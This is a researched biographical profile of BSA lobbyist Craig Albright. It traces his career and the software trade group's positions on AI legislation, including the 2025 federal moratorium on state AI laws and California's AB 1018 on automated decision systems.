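# Craig Albright: a career from congressional staff to head of US government relations at BSA

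## What Craig Albright does, and for whom

Craig Albright is the senior vice president for US government relations at BSA, a trade association of companies that sell software to other businesses. Government relations means informing and persuading lawmakers and officials, and much of it is lobbying. Albright leads that work for BSA in Washington and the states. He joined BSA in 2014, after posts in Congress, the White House and the World Bank.

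His name appears in coverage of AI laws because BSA often responds to new proposals through him, and reporters can use one statement from him to represent the views of dozens of companies. On 4 June 2026, for example, BSA (2026) published his response to the Great American AI Act, a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat.

Albright is one of many lobbyists working on AI. *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026) reports that 3,570 people, or 26% of all registered federal lobbyists, reported lobbying the federal government on AI in 2025. The count comes from Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favours AI regulation. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026) includes data centres and autonomous vehicles in its definition of AI lobbying, so the number working specifically on AI legislation is probably lower.

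### The companies behind BSA

BSA was founded in 1988. Its legal name is BSA Business Software Alliance, Inc., but for some years it used the name BSA | The Software Alliance, which still appeared on its US tax return (*Form 990*) for the year to September 2024. It now calls itself the Business Software Alliance again. It describes itself as the trade association of the enterprise software industry, which makes software for organisations rather than individual consumers.

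BSA had 48 members in June 2024, according to its entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Deutscher Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026). Microsoft is the only one that contributes more than a tenth of the dues. In November 2025, BSA (2025) announced five more global members: Amadeus (travel systems), Avalara (tax software), Cohesity and Veeam (data backup and protection), and PTC (engineering design software).

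Dues brought in $16.2 million of BSA's $29.3 million revenue in the year to September 2024, and settlements brought in another $10.2 million. The settlement money almost certainly came from BSA's older work, pursuing companies that use unlicensed software. BSA reported about 3,200 such enforcement actions in the same year.

BSA (2026) made wider adoption of AI and enterprise software the central aim of its 2026 policy agenda. Wider adoption means more sales for BSA's members, so their interest in regulation differs from that of consumer platforms. Facebook and YouTube make their money mainly from advertising to the public, and their owners tend to worry about laws on children, tracking and what users post. A company that sells payroll or security software has to satisfy a customer's lawyers before it can make a sale. In BSA's staff profile *Craig Albright* (2024), Albright said that members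 compete on privacy and data protection "because that's what their customers demand." He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the commercial logic is sound. A law can help vendors by reassuring cautious buyers, but it will lose them sales if it frightens buyers or loads vendors with duties.

BSA still overlaps with the consumer platforms. Its member Microsoft owns LinkedIn and Xbox, and BSA itself lobbies on children's online safety bills and on Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for their users' posts.

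Businesses that only use AI disagree with BSA's members over a different issue. A retailer that buys a hiring tool would like the seller to take responsibility for the tool's faults, while the seller would like to be responsible only for what it controls. Here too the two groups overlap, since software companies also hire people and may use the same tools.

### The terms of the argument

Suppose a software company builds a program that ranks job applicants, and a hospital chain buys it. The software company is the *developer*, which builds or substantially modifies an AI system. The hospital chain is the *deployer*, which uses an AI system in its own operations. The developer knows how the program works and what data went into it, but may never see an applicant. The deployer sees the applicants and decides whether a person reviews the rejections, but usually can't inspect the program. Any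 bill on such tools has to divide the duties between the two, and changing a few words in a definition can shift a large cost from one to the other.

The ranking program is an example of *high-risk AI*, which is AI used in decisions that grant or deny people important things such as jobs, housing, credit or health care. The label depends on the use and has little to do with technical sophistication, so a crude scoring formula can be high-risk, while a very capable model that drafts advertising copy need not be. BSA told the Bundestag that it had strongly supported the "risk-based approach" of the original proposal for the European Union's AI Act, which reserved the heaviest duties for such uses. This approach probably appeals to BSA's members because it leaves much of what they sell alone.

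Legislators who want companies to look for problems in high-risk AI systems can require an *impact assessment*, in which a company documents a system's risks and how it reduces them, or a *third-party audit*, in which an outside auditor checks the company's compliance. An audit gives the vendor less control, because an outsider examines the product and may reach conclusions that the company would not have written down itself. That is also the argument for audits, since a company that reviews its own work has a reason to be lenient.

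A *frontier model* is one of the most advanced general-purpose AI models. California's SB 53, for example, defines it as a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Laws on frontier models mostly address catastrophic dangers, such as help with making weapons, whereas laws on high-risk AI address unfair or mistaken decisions about individuals. A company that sells tax software is unlikely to train a frontier model, but it may well sell a product that would count as high-risk under a bill.

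*Preemption*, the overriding of state law by federal law on the same subject, affects all of this. Congress can preempt state laws broadly or only on listed topics, and it can replace them with federal rules or with nothing. The *moratorium*, a 2025 proposal in Congress to stop states enforcing AI laws for ten years, was close to replacing them with nothing. A company that sells one product in fifty states has good reason to want a single rule, provided the rule is acceptable to it. In a January 2026 blog post under *Artificial Intelligence*, BSA called federal AI policy and its relation to the new state laws the biggest question of the year.

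### The job

Albright leads the team that deals with Congress, the administration and all the states, according to his official biography, BSA's *Craig Albright*. He is also responsible for devising and carrying out BSA's advocacy strategy across its whole policy agenda, which includes privacy, cybersecurity, trade and government purchasing as well as AI. Having one person oversee federal and state work is practical because the same definitions of developer and deployer appear in both federal and state bills, and a concession in Sacramento can become a precedent in Washington.

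In the 2024 profile, Albright told BSA that its members want it to help policymakers pass new laws so that governments can catch up with technology. This description goes beyond simply opposing regulation, but it does not specify which laws. The profile was promotional, and only his positions on actual bills can show how accurate the description is.

ProPublica's *Bsa , The Software Alliance Pac* also lists him in a smaller role, as treasurer of BSA's political action committee in the 2024 election cycle. The committee, which collects donations for political campaigns, spent $38,131 over that cycle. BSA reported $2,544,374 in lobbying expenses on its tax return for a single year, so campaign money looks like a very minor part of how it seeks influence. On the same return, BSA put Albright's pay at $455,820, the fourth highest among the staff it listed.

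### One quarter of lobbying

Federal law requires organisations that employ lobbyists to report their lobbying every quarter. BSA's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for January to March, signed on 20 April 2026, lists four of its staff as lobbyists: Albright, Bruce Miller, Danielle Brown and Jessica Salmoiraghi. Albright is listed under all seven subject areas, including computing, intellectual property, defence and law enforcement, which suggests that he still does lobbying himself as well as running the team.

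Under AI, BSA listed "the development of Artificial Intelligence generally" and nine bills. Two are the House and Senate versions of one act, so the nine bills amount to eight measures.

| Measure, as BSA listed it | Number | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | S. 146, H.R. 633 | Intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes |
| CREATE AI Act | H.R. 2385 | Shared computing and data for AI researchers |
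| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | S. 1792 | Protection for employees who report AI dangers or violations |
| RISE Act | S. 2081 | Limits on AI developers' liability when professionals use their tools |
| Adversarial AI Act | H.R. 4142 | Federal agencies' use of AI from rival states such as China |
| SANDBOX Act | S. 2750 | Temporary waivers of federal rules for companies testing AI |
| GAIN AI Act | S. 3150 | Priority for American buyers of advanced AI chips |
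| Overwatch AI Act | H.R. 6875 | Congressional review of AI chip exports |

A year earlier, BSA's *Lobbying Report* (2025) listed the same four lobbyists but only three AI bill numbers. The list probably grew because there were more AI bills to follow. Its growth is weaker evidence that BSA worked harder on each bill. The TAKE IT DOWN Act had been law since May 2025, so its entry on the 2026 list may be left over from the year before.

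For computing issues, including AI, BSA reported contacts with both houses of Congress, the White House Office, the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the US Trade Representative. Filers list contacts by subject area, not by bill, so the form doesn't show whether BSA discussed the SANDBOX Act with the White House or only with senators. Filers also don't have to state whether they support a bill, what wording they asked for, or whom they met. None of the eight measures is a general override of state AI laws, which BSA had called the biggest question of the year. If Albright's team lobbied on an override that quarter, the work would fall under the word "generally".

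The spending total on such a form is only an estimate, rounded to the nearest $10,000. According to the Public Affairs Council (2026), an association for people in Albright's line of work, it should include staff pay for time spent lobbying, a share of overheads, fees to outside consultants, and dues to coalitions and trade associations. Members therefore include part of what they pay BSA in their own totals, so adding the totals together counts some money twice. Filers may also choose among three accounting methods, one of which leaves out grassroots campaigns, including public posts on social media. BSA's tax return gives a more useful annual figure, because the tax definition of lobbying also covers state legislation. The $2.5 million was about 8% of everything BSA spent that year.

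Outside firms that lobby for BSA file separately, so BSA's own report lists fewer than half of the people registered to lobby for it. Crossroads Strategies, a Washington lobbying firm, registered to represent BSA from 15 March 2026 on AI, privacy, intellectual property, cybersecurity and quantum technology. Its *Lobbying Registration* (2026) lists nine lobbyists, eight of whom previously worked in Congress, and none of the nine appears in BSA's report. The US Senate database also holds another outside lobbyist's filing for BSA, on digital trade and AI.

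BSA's members also lobby for themselves. In *Reeling from Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums*, the political reform group Issue One reviewed filings for the same quarter and found that Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI hired 307 lobbyists between them. Microsoft therefore lobbies in Washington both directly and through BSA, and its own requests may differ from BSA's.

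The federal reports do not cover state lobbying, which is half of Albright's brief. CalMatters' *Business Software Alliance* lists Madison Dwelley and Yarelie Magallon as testifying for BSA on a California bill, SB 947, in June 2026. Bloomberg Government, which has analysed the federal forms since 2016, tells subscribers that the forms "capture a slice of lobbying" and not the complete picture.

### Where the information comes from

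The law at least requires the filings. Most of the rest of the public record on Albright comes from BSA: his biography, its press statements, its blog, and press excerpts that it chose to repost. The excerpts need the most caution. BSA's excerpt from an article on the technology news site Nextgov/FCW, Kelley (2024), *BSA SVP US Government Relations Craig Albright Comments on Trump Pick*, opens with the word "Similarly". Someone else had evidently just made a comparable point, and BSA left that person out. BSA also cut a Politico newsletter, Miller (2025), *BSA SVP Government Relations Craig Albright Comments on Kratsios' Understanding*, to a passage that begins with Albright's name. These excerpts are reasonable evidence of what he said, but poor evidence of how other people answered him or how much weight the reporter gave him.

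Albright also made these statements on behalf of his employer. They are good evidence of what BSA wanted, or was willing to support publicly, on a given date. They don't establish what he would say if he worked somewhere else, or which BSA members pushed for a position and which only tolerated it.

Outside accounts of his career add less than their number suggests, because they draw on BSA's own material. *Craig Albright*, a biography on the website of the Federalist Society, a conservative and libertarian lawyers' group, repeats BSA's text almost word for word. The Hill's *Software Alliance bulks up*, a news story from the time of his hiring, confirms that he came to BSA from the World Bank and the White House, but its reporter was working from BSA's announcement.

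## Congress, the White House, the World Bank and BSA, 1997 to 2024

BSA's biography of Albright gives no dates for the jobs he held before 2014. It lists the White House before Congress, although he worked in Congress both before and after the White House. Press reports and a White House announcement establish most of the order, and arithmetic narrows down the rest.

### From Michigan to Congress

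Albright comes from the Detroit area and has an economics degree from Michigan State University. While he was a student, an internship at the Michigan Capitol turned into a job, and he told BSA that he "helped pass a bill on drinking water into law" during that time. He didn't name the bill or its sponsor, so the size of his role is hard to judge. He moved to Washington in 1997, after graduating, and went to work in Congress.

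Some time in the next nine years, he became legislative director to Joe Knollenberg, a Republican who represented suburbs of Detroit. A legislative director leads the staff who follow bills, draft the member's proposals and advise on votes. Albright was also Knollenberg's campaign manager, a separate job because House staff may not do campaign work on official time. He held both jobs before moving to the White House, but their exact dates are uncertain.

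### The White House

His first known White House post was deputy assistant to Vice President Dick Cheney for legislative affairs. The vice president presides over the Senate, breaks its tie votes, and has his own staff to deal with Congress.

The White House's *Personnel Announcement* of 3 November 2006 named Albright special assistant to President George W. Bush for legislative affairs. It described his work for Cheney as recent but gave no start date. Much of the work in legislative affairs resembles lobbying on the president's behalf. Staff explain the president's proposals to members of Congress, count likely votes and report back on what members want in return.

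When BSA hired Albright in 2014, The Hill described him as a former "top assistant" to Bush and Cheney. This slightly overstates his seniority, since special assistants to the president rank below assistants and deputy assistants, and several usually work in legislative affairs at once.

Four days after the announcement, Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. Albright therefore spent nearly all of his roughly fourteen months on Bush's staff dealing with a Democratic Congress.

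### Back to Congress

Toeplitz (2008) reported in *Michigan*, a short January 2008 item for the Capitol Hill newspaper Roll Call, that Knollenberg had hired "White House aide Craig Albright" as his chief of staff. This report is the source for placing the chief of staff job after the White House. A chief of staff runs the office, including its hiring and budget, and is usually the member's closest adviser.

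Knollenberg needed an experienced chief of staff. His previous one, Trent Wisecup, had left in early November, and in 2006 Knollenberg had faced his first close race in more than a decade. Democrats thought they could win the seat and had recruited Gary Peters, a former state lottery commissioner, to run. Albright knew the office and had already managed a campaign for Knollenberg, so he was an obvious choice for an election year. Peters won the seat in November 2008, and Knollenberg left Congress the following January.

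Albright was also chief of staff to Kay Granger, a Texas Republican, most likely in 2009. According to BSA's biography, he spent more than 12 years in the federal government and then four years at the World Bank. He joined BSA in March 2014, which puts his move to the bank in about early 2010. Since he came to Washington only in 1997, he could hardly have completed more than 12 years in government by the time Knollenberg left office. He must have worked in government during 2009, and the job with Granger is the only one of his listed jobs that fits.

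### The World Bank

Albright was the World Bank Group's special representative for the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The Group lends money to developing countries and advises their governments, and it depends partly on contributions from richer members, including these four.

According to BSA, the job meant managing relations with officials, business executives, think tank academics and civil society leaders. The Hill added that he advised two successive presidents of the bank on overall strategy. These would have been Robert Zoellick and Jim Yong Kim, who took over in 2012. *Jay Heimbach*, a World Bank staff biography of someone who held a very similar post, describes the purpose of the job more directly as "managing relationships with key donor governments". Heimbach has also been a principal at a Washington government relations firm, so the bank seems to have wanted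 people with this kind of experience.

Congress provides the money for American contributions to the World Bank, and Albright now dealt with Congress on behalf of an outside institution with its own requests. This was closer to his later work at BSA than anything he had done as a congressional aide.

### Joining BSA

BSA hired Albright as vice president for legislative strategy, and he almost certainly started on Thursday, 6 March 2014. The Hill reported that he started "on Thursday", and that President Obama had picked BSA's former chief executive, Robert Holleyman, for a trade post the week before. The American Presidency Project's *Presidential Nominations Sent to the Senate* (2014) dates Holleyman's nomination to 27 February.

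BSA was changing leaders at the time. Ehart (2014), in *Former BSA chief tapped for trade post*, reported that Holleyman had run it from 1990 to April 2013. Ehart also put BSA's revenue at $60 million, about twice its revenue in the year to September 2024. Holleyman's successor, Victoria Espinel, started on 3 September 2013, according to Advanced Television's *Ex-White House IP chief to head Software Alliance*. She had been the first US intellectual property enforcement coordinator, a White House post under Obama, and had earlier worked on intellectual property for the US Trade Representative.

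Albright was one of Espinel's first major hires. In a press statement, she praised his experience in Congress, at the White House and at the World Bank. BSA evidently hired him for his knowledge of government, since none of his known jobs had been mainly about technology. His party background probably helped too, because a trade association needs votes from both parties. Every politician he had worked for in Washington was a Republican, while Espinel had just left a Democratic White House.

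### The work before AI

In his early years at BSA, Albright wrote blog posts about its annual fly-ins, in which executives from member companies come to Washington to meet members of Congress. A lawmaker may pay more attention to the head of a software company than to its lobbyist, especially if the company employs people in the lawmaker's district. One delegation included Bentley, CA Technologies, Datastax, IBM and SAS. According to BSA, it raised four subjects:

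- reform of the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, a 1986 law on when the government can obtain emails and other stored messages;
- the movement of data across borders;
- the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that the United States abandoned in January 2017;
- computer science education.

The first two matter a great deal to companies that store other organisations' data, because a customer may hesitate to put its records on a vendor's computers if the police can read them without a warrant, or if a foreign government can demand that they stay inside its borders. Albright also took part in a Federalist Society event on technology companies and national security, where his panel discussed the companies' duties to assist the government.

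Privacy law became a larger subject later in the decade. In March 2019, *Tech Mobilizes K Street in Privacy Fight* (Gangitano, 2019) quoted Albright on how companies' lobbying differed with their size. He said those just starting to invest in policy work had fewer people and less time for it, while larger companies were investing more. This difference is obvious, and it is a large part of the case for a trade association. A small software company can't keep its own staff in Washington to follow every privacy bill, but its BSA dues help pay for Albright's team to do that work.

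Albright was still lobbying on privacy in 2024, along with government purchasing and online content. A U.S. Senate filing from that year lists him as a lobbyist on the American Privacy Rights Act, the FIT Procurement Act and the Kids Online Safety Act, among others. BSA specified that its interest in the Kids Online Safety Act was the bill's effect on business-to-business software. It was probably trying to keep its members from being covered by rules that Congress meant for social media.

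### FedRAMP

One of the clearer legislative successes Albright has written about also concerns government purchasing. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, dates from 2011 and approves cloud services for federal agencies. A cloud service runs on the vendor's computers, so an agency that buys one has to trust the vendor with its data. Without a common programme, a vendor with ten agencies as customers could face ten separate security reviews. Under FedRAMP, an outside assessor normally tests the service against a shared set of requirements, and other agencies can reuse the results.

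The programme had no law of its own for its first decade. In December 2022, Congress passed one as part of the annual defence bill, requiring agencies to presume that an existing security assessment was adequate. In a post for BSA, Albright credited a bipartisan effort led by Gerald Connolly, a Virginia Democrat, and called the law an important step towards realising the programme's vision.

BSA's members had a direct commercial interest in this, because each repeated review costs a vendor money and delays a sale. It is harder to say how much BSA's lobbying contributed. Albright called Connolly a "longtime champion" of the programme, so Connolly may have needed little persuading. BSA was also willing to support a system that relied on outside assessors, at least where passing one review opened up many customers.

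### Promotions and rankings

BSA changed Albright's title twice. He was still vice president for legislative strategy on 3 May 2022, when he appeared in Washingtonian's *Washington DC's 500 Most Influential People* (2022). By 7 December, when The Hill (2022) published its yearly list of top lobbyists, he was vice president of US government relations.

The new title probably came with a wider job. An undated biography on the Federalist Society website says only that he "leads BSA's engagement with the US Congress". The Org, a website of company organisation charts, listed him as vice president for US government relations, responsible for Congress, the administration and all the states, so he seems to have taken on state legislation before he became senior vice president.

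That second promotion came in the first half of 2024. Axios still called him vice president on 5 February. By 9 June, BSA's online list of press items called him senior vice president in an entry about draft privacy legislation, next to an item from 21 May. The Org still showed the old title that June, but its page was most likely out of date.

BSA's biography also cites, without years, Albright's places among The Hill's "Top 100 association lobbyists" and Washingtonian magazine's most influential people. The Hill listed him every year from 2019 to 2022 (The Hill, 2019, 2020, 2021, 2022). His name comes first among the association lobbyists in 2022 because the list is alphabetical. The Hill (2023) and The Hill (2024) named his BSA colleagues Danielle Brown and Bruce Miller instead. "Top 100" may be BSA's own round number, since the association category had more than a hundred entries in 2023.

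Washingtonian included Albright in its lists of influential people at least twice. *Washington's Most Influential People* (2021) named 250 experts and advocates outside government, including Albright and Espinel, and the magazine doubled the number to 500 the next year. These lists are fair evidence that reporters and editors in Washington knew who he was, but weak evidence that he influenced any particular law, because they are based on reputation and don't link people to specific results.

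### The yearly agendas, and the turn to AI

BSA publishes an annual policy agenda of what it wants from US lawmakers, and Albright wrote posts introducing several of these agendas. The 2022 agenda had ten priorities for the enterprise technology industry. With the 2023 agenda, BSA wrote to House and Senate leaders asking them to advance what it called the first "National Agenda for Digital Transformation". Digital transformation means moving an organisation's work onto modern software, which BSA's members sell.

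BSA's 2024 agenda put AI first. As Axios reported, BSA asked Congress to pass laws on bias and discrimination by AI, in particular to require impact assessments for high-risk uses. BSA also asked for a strong federal privacy law, protection against cyberattacks, enforcement of digital trade agreements and better access to science and technology education for groups that had historically lacked it.

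Before making its request on AI, BSA had commented in detail on the AI provisions of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, a 2022 bill that never became law. In the weeks before the agenda came out, its staff also discussed AI and privacy with members of the commerce committees in both houses. Albright said in a statement that BSA would be "a loud voice calling for meaningful legislation."

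BSA was asking for new duties on its own industry, but they were fairly easy for its members to accept. Companies would carry out the impact assessments themselves, and Axios mentioned no request for third-party audits. Large vendors such as Microsoft and IBM could also handle the paperwork more easily than a small competitor could. Still, BSA was asking for a binding law, and it later used that position in arguing against AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions.

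Axios thought Congress was unlikely to act in 2024 because elections and fights over government funding would take up most of its attention, and expected the states and the White House to keep leading on AI. Congress did not pass the law BSA wanted that year. In September, Merica (2024), *BSA SVP US GR Emphasizes Importance of Tech Education on Policy Development*, an Associated Press story, quoted Albright saying of AI that "we are pushing on an open door" in Congress. He meant that members wanted to learn about AI, and many probably did, but agreeing to a briefing commits a member to much less than voting for a bill.

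## November 2024 to December 2025: the proposed pause on state AI laws and a California bill on automated decisions

After Donald Trump won the November 2024 presidential election, reporters asked Albright what BSA hoped the new administration would do on AI. In most of his answers, he talked about wider adoption of AI by businesses and government agencies.

### The incoming administration

In BSA's *SVP US Govt Relations Craig Albright Comments on AI Coordination* (2024), an excerpt from the trade publication Inside AI Policy, Albright said having one person coordinate AI strategy across the federal government could help. He also suggested that White House guidelines for the government's own use of AI could become the basis for a broader approach across the economy. A day later, in an Associated Press story excerpted in BSA's *SVP US Govt Relations Craig Albright Comments on National AI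 Laws* (2024), he welcomed Trump's promise not to stifle AI and said national laws would "be good for developing markets for the technology." Trump had campaigned on repealing President Biden's executive order on AI, so Albright was asking for laws the new administration hadn't offered.

When Trump chose the investor David Sacks as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, Albright told Kelley that Sacks understood the business and policy conditions for innovation and could help spread the technology. A lobbyist has little to lose by praising an appointee, since he has to work with whoever gets the job.

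In BSA's *Rep. Obernolte Has Unique Opportunity to Prioritize Tech Policy* (2025), Albright said Representative Obernolte could make a major contribution on AI, but would have to convince others in leadership positions that his proposals were well thought through and had enough support. Albright had worked in the House for years and knew that a bill with expert backing may never get a vote.

In February 2025, Albright welcomed remarks about the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) by Michael Kratsios, Trump's nominee to run the White House science office. NIST is a federal agency that writes voluntary guidelines on AI and many other subjects. Albright told Miller that NIST's work would "clearly" be a priority in the administration's AI Action Plan, due that July. Vendors that already follow NIST's guidelines could comply fairly cheaply with a law based on them.

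The states were moving faster than the federal government on AI legislation. By May 2025, Albright had seen the increase in state AI bills that he had predicted six months earlier. But in BSA's *Increased Wave in State AI Legislation* (2025), he said the election had emboldened opponents of AI regulation and that officials were afraid of hurting their economies by moving too fast.

### HR 1 and the ten-year pause

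That same month, the House narrowly passed HR 1, the tax and spending bill that Trump called the "One Big Beautiful Bill". Albright discussed the bill's technology provisions in BSA's *What to Watch on Tech in Congress' Tax Bill* (2025).

Albright was most enthusiastic about the tax deduction for research. For almost 70 years, companies could deduct the full cost of research at once, but from 2022 they had to spread the deduction over several years. HR 1 restored the immediate deduction for five years, for research done in the United States. Albright called this "a great step" and said BSA would keep pressing for a permanent version. He also welcomed $500 million for the Commerce Department to modernise federal computer systems with commercial AI, which BSA's members might supply.

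He was much more guarded about the bill's ten-year moratorium on state laws covering AI models and automated decision systems. He wrote that it was meant to prevent a "potential worst-case scenario" of conflicting and unworkable state laws. He warned that it might be dropped because of procedural obstacles in the Senate, but said it had at least brought the idea of a pause further into public debate. He had discussed the subject the week before with MLex, a regulatory news service, but nothing he repeated from that interview endorsed the moratorium.

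His next statement, three paragraphs published by BSA (2025) on 26 June, went only slightly further. It addressed the Senate's version, which tied the pause to federal broadband money. He again explained the purpose of the pause, and added that conflicting laws would burden companies that use AI as well as those that develop it. He also said that BSA supported "clear and consistent national standards", though the moratorium contained none.

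In a letter to Senate leaders published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) on 9 June, a group of business associations said they "strongly support" the ten-year moratorium. Albright was more cautious, probably because his team works in the states, where legislators of both parties would resent a trade association that had campaigned to suspend their laws. BSA's members may also have disagreed among themselves.

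The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. A five-year compromise had already failed to win enough support, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*. The Markup attributed the defeat to a handful of Republicans who joined a united Democratic opposition, after pressure from groups as different as the Teamsters union and the National Association of Evangelicals. The margin exaggerates Republican opposition to the idea, because its supporters had little reason to vote for the provision once it was going to lose.

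HR 1 became law three days later with a permanent deduction for domestic research, the provision BSA had most clearly requested. BSA continued to object to differing state AI laws. In July, BSA (2025) reposted a comment by Albright's colleague Aaron Cooper, who said that a "patchwork of 50 different state laws" would make AI harder for businesses to use. In December, Trump issued an executive order seeking to preempt state AI laws, and BSA (2025) published Albright's response. He welcomed the order's emphasis on a national approach and its instruction to prepare legislation, but did not directly endorse overriding state laws by executive order. He said the best way forward was legislation "grounded in areas of consensus."

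### What AB 1018 required

The moratorium would have stopped California from enforcing AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions that was then halfway through the state legislature. Its author was Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a Democrat from the San Francisco Bay Area, who had failed with similar bills in 2023 and 2024. The state Assembly passed AB 1018 by 50 votes to 16 on 2 June 2025.

The bill covered systems that produce a score, classification or recommendation used to "make or facilitate" a consequential decision. Consequential decisions included those in the usual high-risk areas and in others, such as elections and legal services. If a hospital chain used a program to rank job applicants, the program's developer would have to test how accurate it was and whether it was likely to affect racial or other protected groups differently, then pay an outside auditor to check that the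 developer had complied. The hospital chain, as deployer, would have to tell applicants about the program and let them correct mistakes and appeal. A court could impose a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation.

Bauer-Kahan said the bill was needed because flawed data and design can make automated decisions unfair, and because the people affected usually don't know that a system was involved, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Automated decision systems* (2025). The bill's co-sponsors, the service workers' union SEIU California and the advocacy group TechEquity, wanted companies to test these tools before using them on the public and someone independent to verify the tests.

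The co-sponsors wrote that banks' lending models were twice as likely to deny Black applicants as white applicants with the same finances. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Automated decision systems* (2025) cites the same investigation but puts the difference at 80% and attributes the denials to lenders, with algorithms playing a major role. The co-sponsors somewhat overstated the finding, but an 80% gap is still very large. The committee also described Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which learned from ten years of mostly male résumés and marked women down. Amazon found the bias by testing, which supports requiring tests.

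Bauer-Kahan made large concessions when the bill reached the Senate Judiciary Committee on 15 July. She removed the right to opt out of an automated decision, dropped audits of deployers, delayed audits of developers until 2030 and reduced the number of local prosecutors who could sue. In a BSA statement the next day, Albright called the amendments "not sufficient" and urged legislators to stop the bill. He set out his full case in August in BSA's *Reverse Course on AB 1018*.

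### Which uses should count

Albright's first objection was that the bill covered far more than high-risk AI. He gave the example of a mapping app, arguing that someone could view its suggested routes as affecting the "quality" of a person's transportation. The April text gave this reading some support, because it listed transportation among essential utilities and covered decisions that materially affected the quality of those services. The example still sounds far-fetched, and a company would have had a good defence, though it might have needed a lawyer to present it.

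On 18 August, in a LinkedIn post quoted by BSA (2025), he pointed readers to the State Water Board's comments on the bill. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Automated decision systems* (2025) summarises the board's complaint that the definition was vague and could include Excel workbooks. The board was a better example because it had no software to sell, although an agency that expects new costs has its own reasons to read a bill broadly. Staff of the Assembly privacy committee, which Bauer-Kahan chaired, had conceded in April that the terms were broad and arguably covered tools with little risk of discrimination.

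Albright proposed covering only systems that "actually determine" whether a person gets an important benefit or opportunity. That would exclude the mapping app and most spreadsheets. It could also exclude the program that ranks job applicants, because a manager formally makes the decision. Managers often accept what a program recommends. The Assembly committee described a case in which Toronto used a system to predict when bacteria made its beaches unsafe. Officials never overrode the system, and beaches stayed open on 64% of the unsafe days.

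Bauer-Kahan's 2024 bill had used a test between the two, covering systems that were a "substantial factor" in a decision. It defined that phrase as anything capable of changing the outcome, which would probably still have been too broad for BSA. A stricter definition could have addressed many of Albright's complaints without exempting every system in which a person makes the final decision.

### Five companies and one hospital

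Albright's second objection concerned responsibility, and he illustrated it with a chain of five companies:

1. The first develops a general-purpose AI model.
2. The second creates a platform on which other businesses can build applications with the model.
3. The third uses the platform to build an application for health care.
4. The fourth modifies the application to help hospitals decide which patients to treat first.
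5. The fifth is a hospital, which may modify it again for its own patients.

He argued that AB 1018 risked treating all five as developers of a high-risk system. "Businesses can't evaluate what they don't know," he wrote. The model maker, for example, may not know that the hospital exists, so it can't test how well the final product ranks the hospital's patients.

The bill's definitions partly support him. A developer was anyone who designed, coded, substantially modified or otherwise produced a system that made or facilitated a consequential decision, and a system could qualify because of how someone else used it. But developers had to evaluate only "developer-approved uses", meaning the consequential decisions they intended the system for, and any reasonably foreseeable fine-tuning (further training on new data). The Assembly committee's staff wrote that this kept developers from being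 "on the hook for unintended uses". A deployer that went beyond the approved uses could take on the developer's duties if its decisions affected about 6,000 people or more in three years.

On this reading, a model maker that never intended its model for such decisions would have had no uses to test. The fourth company, which deliberately made a tool for ranking patients, would have had to do most of the work, which is roughly consistent with Albright's own principle. His post never mentioned developer-approved uses. The model maker might still have counted as a developer and had to pay an auditor and assign an employee to compliance, and lawyers could have argued for years over which fine-tuning was foreseeable. Albright's complaint about the definition was therefore fair, but he overstated what it would have required of companies early in the chain.

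The original bill also partly addressed his point about knowledge. Auditors would have examined the performance of widely used systems in practice and sent the results to the developer, who would have had to take them into account. Bauer-Kahan removed those audits in July after a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected. This reduced the burden on deployers but also left developers with less information about how customers were using their products.

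### Audits and enforcement

Albright argued that third-party AI auditing was a young industry without common standards, and that no one could be sure it would be ready by 2030. He said California would also be getting ahead of international work on AI standards. Instead of audits, he proposed that developers and deployers of high-risk systems carry out impact assessments and run risk management programmes, which they could do immediately.

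The lack of standards was a real problem. A 2024 federal report, which the Senate committee cited in favour of audits, called them central to accountability but also said that "much work is required" to create standards for them. Albright overstated his case when he claimed that the bill's audits went far beyond any existing regulation. New York City already required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, although its law covered only employment. BSA had accepted outside assessors in FedRAMP, which has shared requirements, so its objection to AI audits seems to be at least partly about timing and standards. But Albright did not propose delaying the audits until standards existed. His alternative left companies to assess themselves, which the co-sponsors had specifically wanted to avoid.

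Albright also objected that the attorney general, local prosecutors, the Civil Rights Department and the Labor Commissioner could all bring cases, because he feared that courts would reach conflicting interpretations. He wanted only the attorney general to enforce the bill. The bill created no new right for individuals to sue, as the Chamber of Commerce's coalition acknowledged, but a company's compliance could be used as evidence in discrimination suits under existing law.

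A single enforcer would probably be more consistent, but it would be easier to overwhelm. The state Department of Justice estimated that it would need three more deputy attorneys general for its work under the bill, even with other agencies sharing enforcement. Three more lawyers could not monitor every automated decision about jobs, loans and medical care in a state of nearly 40 million people.

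Albright's post did not address the bill's requirements for notices and appeals, which its supporters considered central. Those requirements applied mainly to deployers, while most of his arguments were for protecting developers.

### Why the bill stalled, and how it died

On 5 September, new amendments exempted generative AI systems, which removed much of the problem for the first company in Albright's chain. A week later, on the last day of the session's regular business, Bauer-Kahan delayed the bill until 2026. Her office's *1018 Legislative Update* (2025) says the delay was to allow more time to talk to interested groups and the governor's office.

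Industry opposition clearly helped stall the bill. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) reported that the industry's concerns "helped scuttle" it. Samantha Gordon of TechEquity told CalMatters (2025) that she had seen more lobbyists trying to kill the bill that week than for any other AI bill. She also believed it could have passed, and that its supporters paused it to work with Governor Gavin Newsom. If she was right, the risk of a veto mattered more than a shortage of votes.

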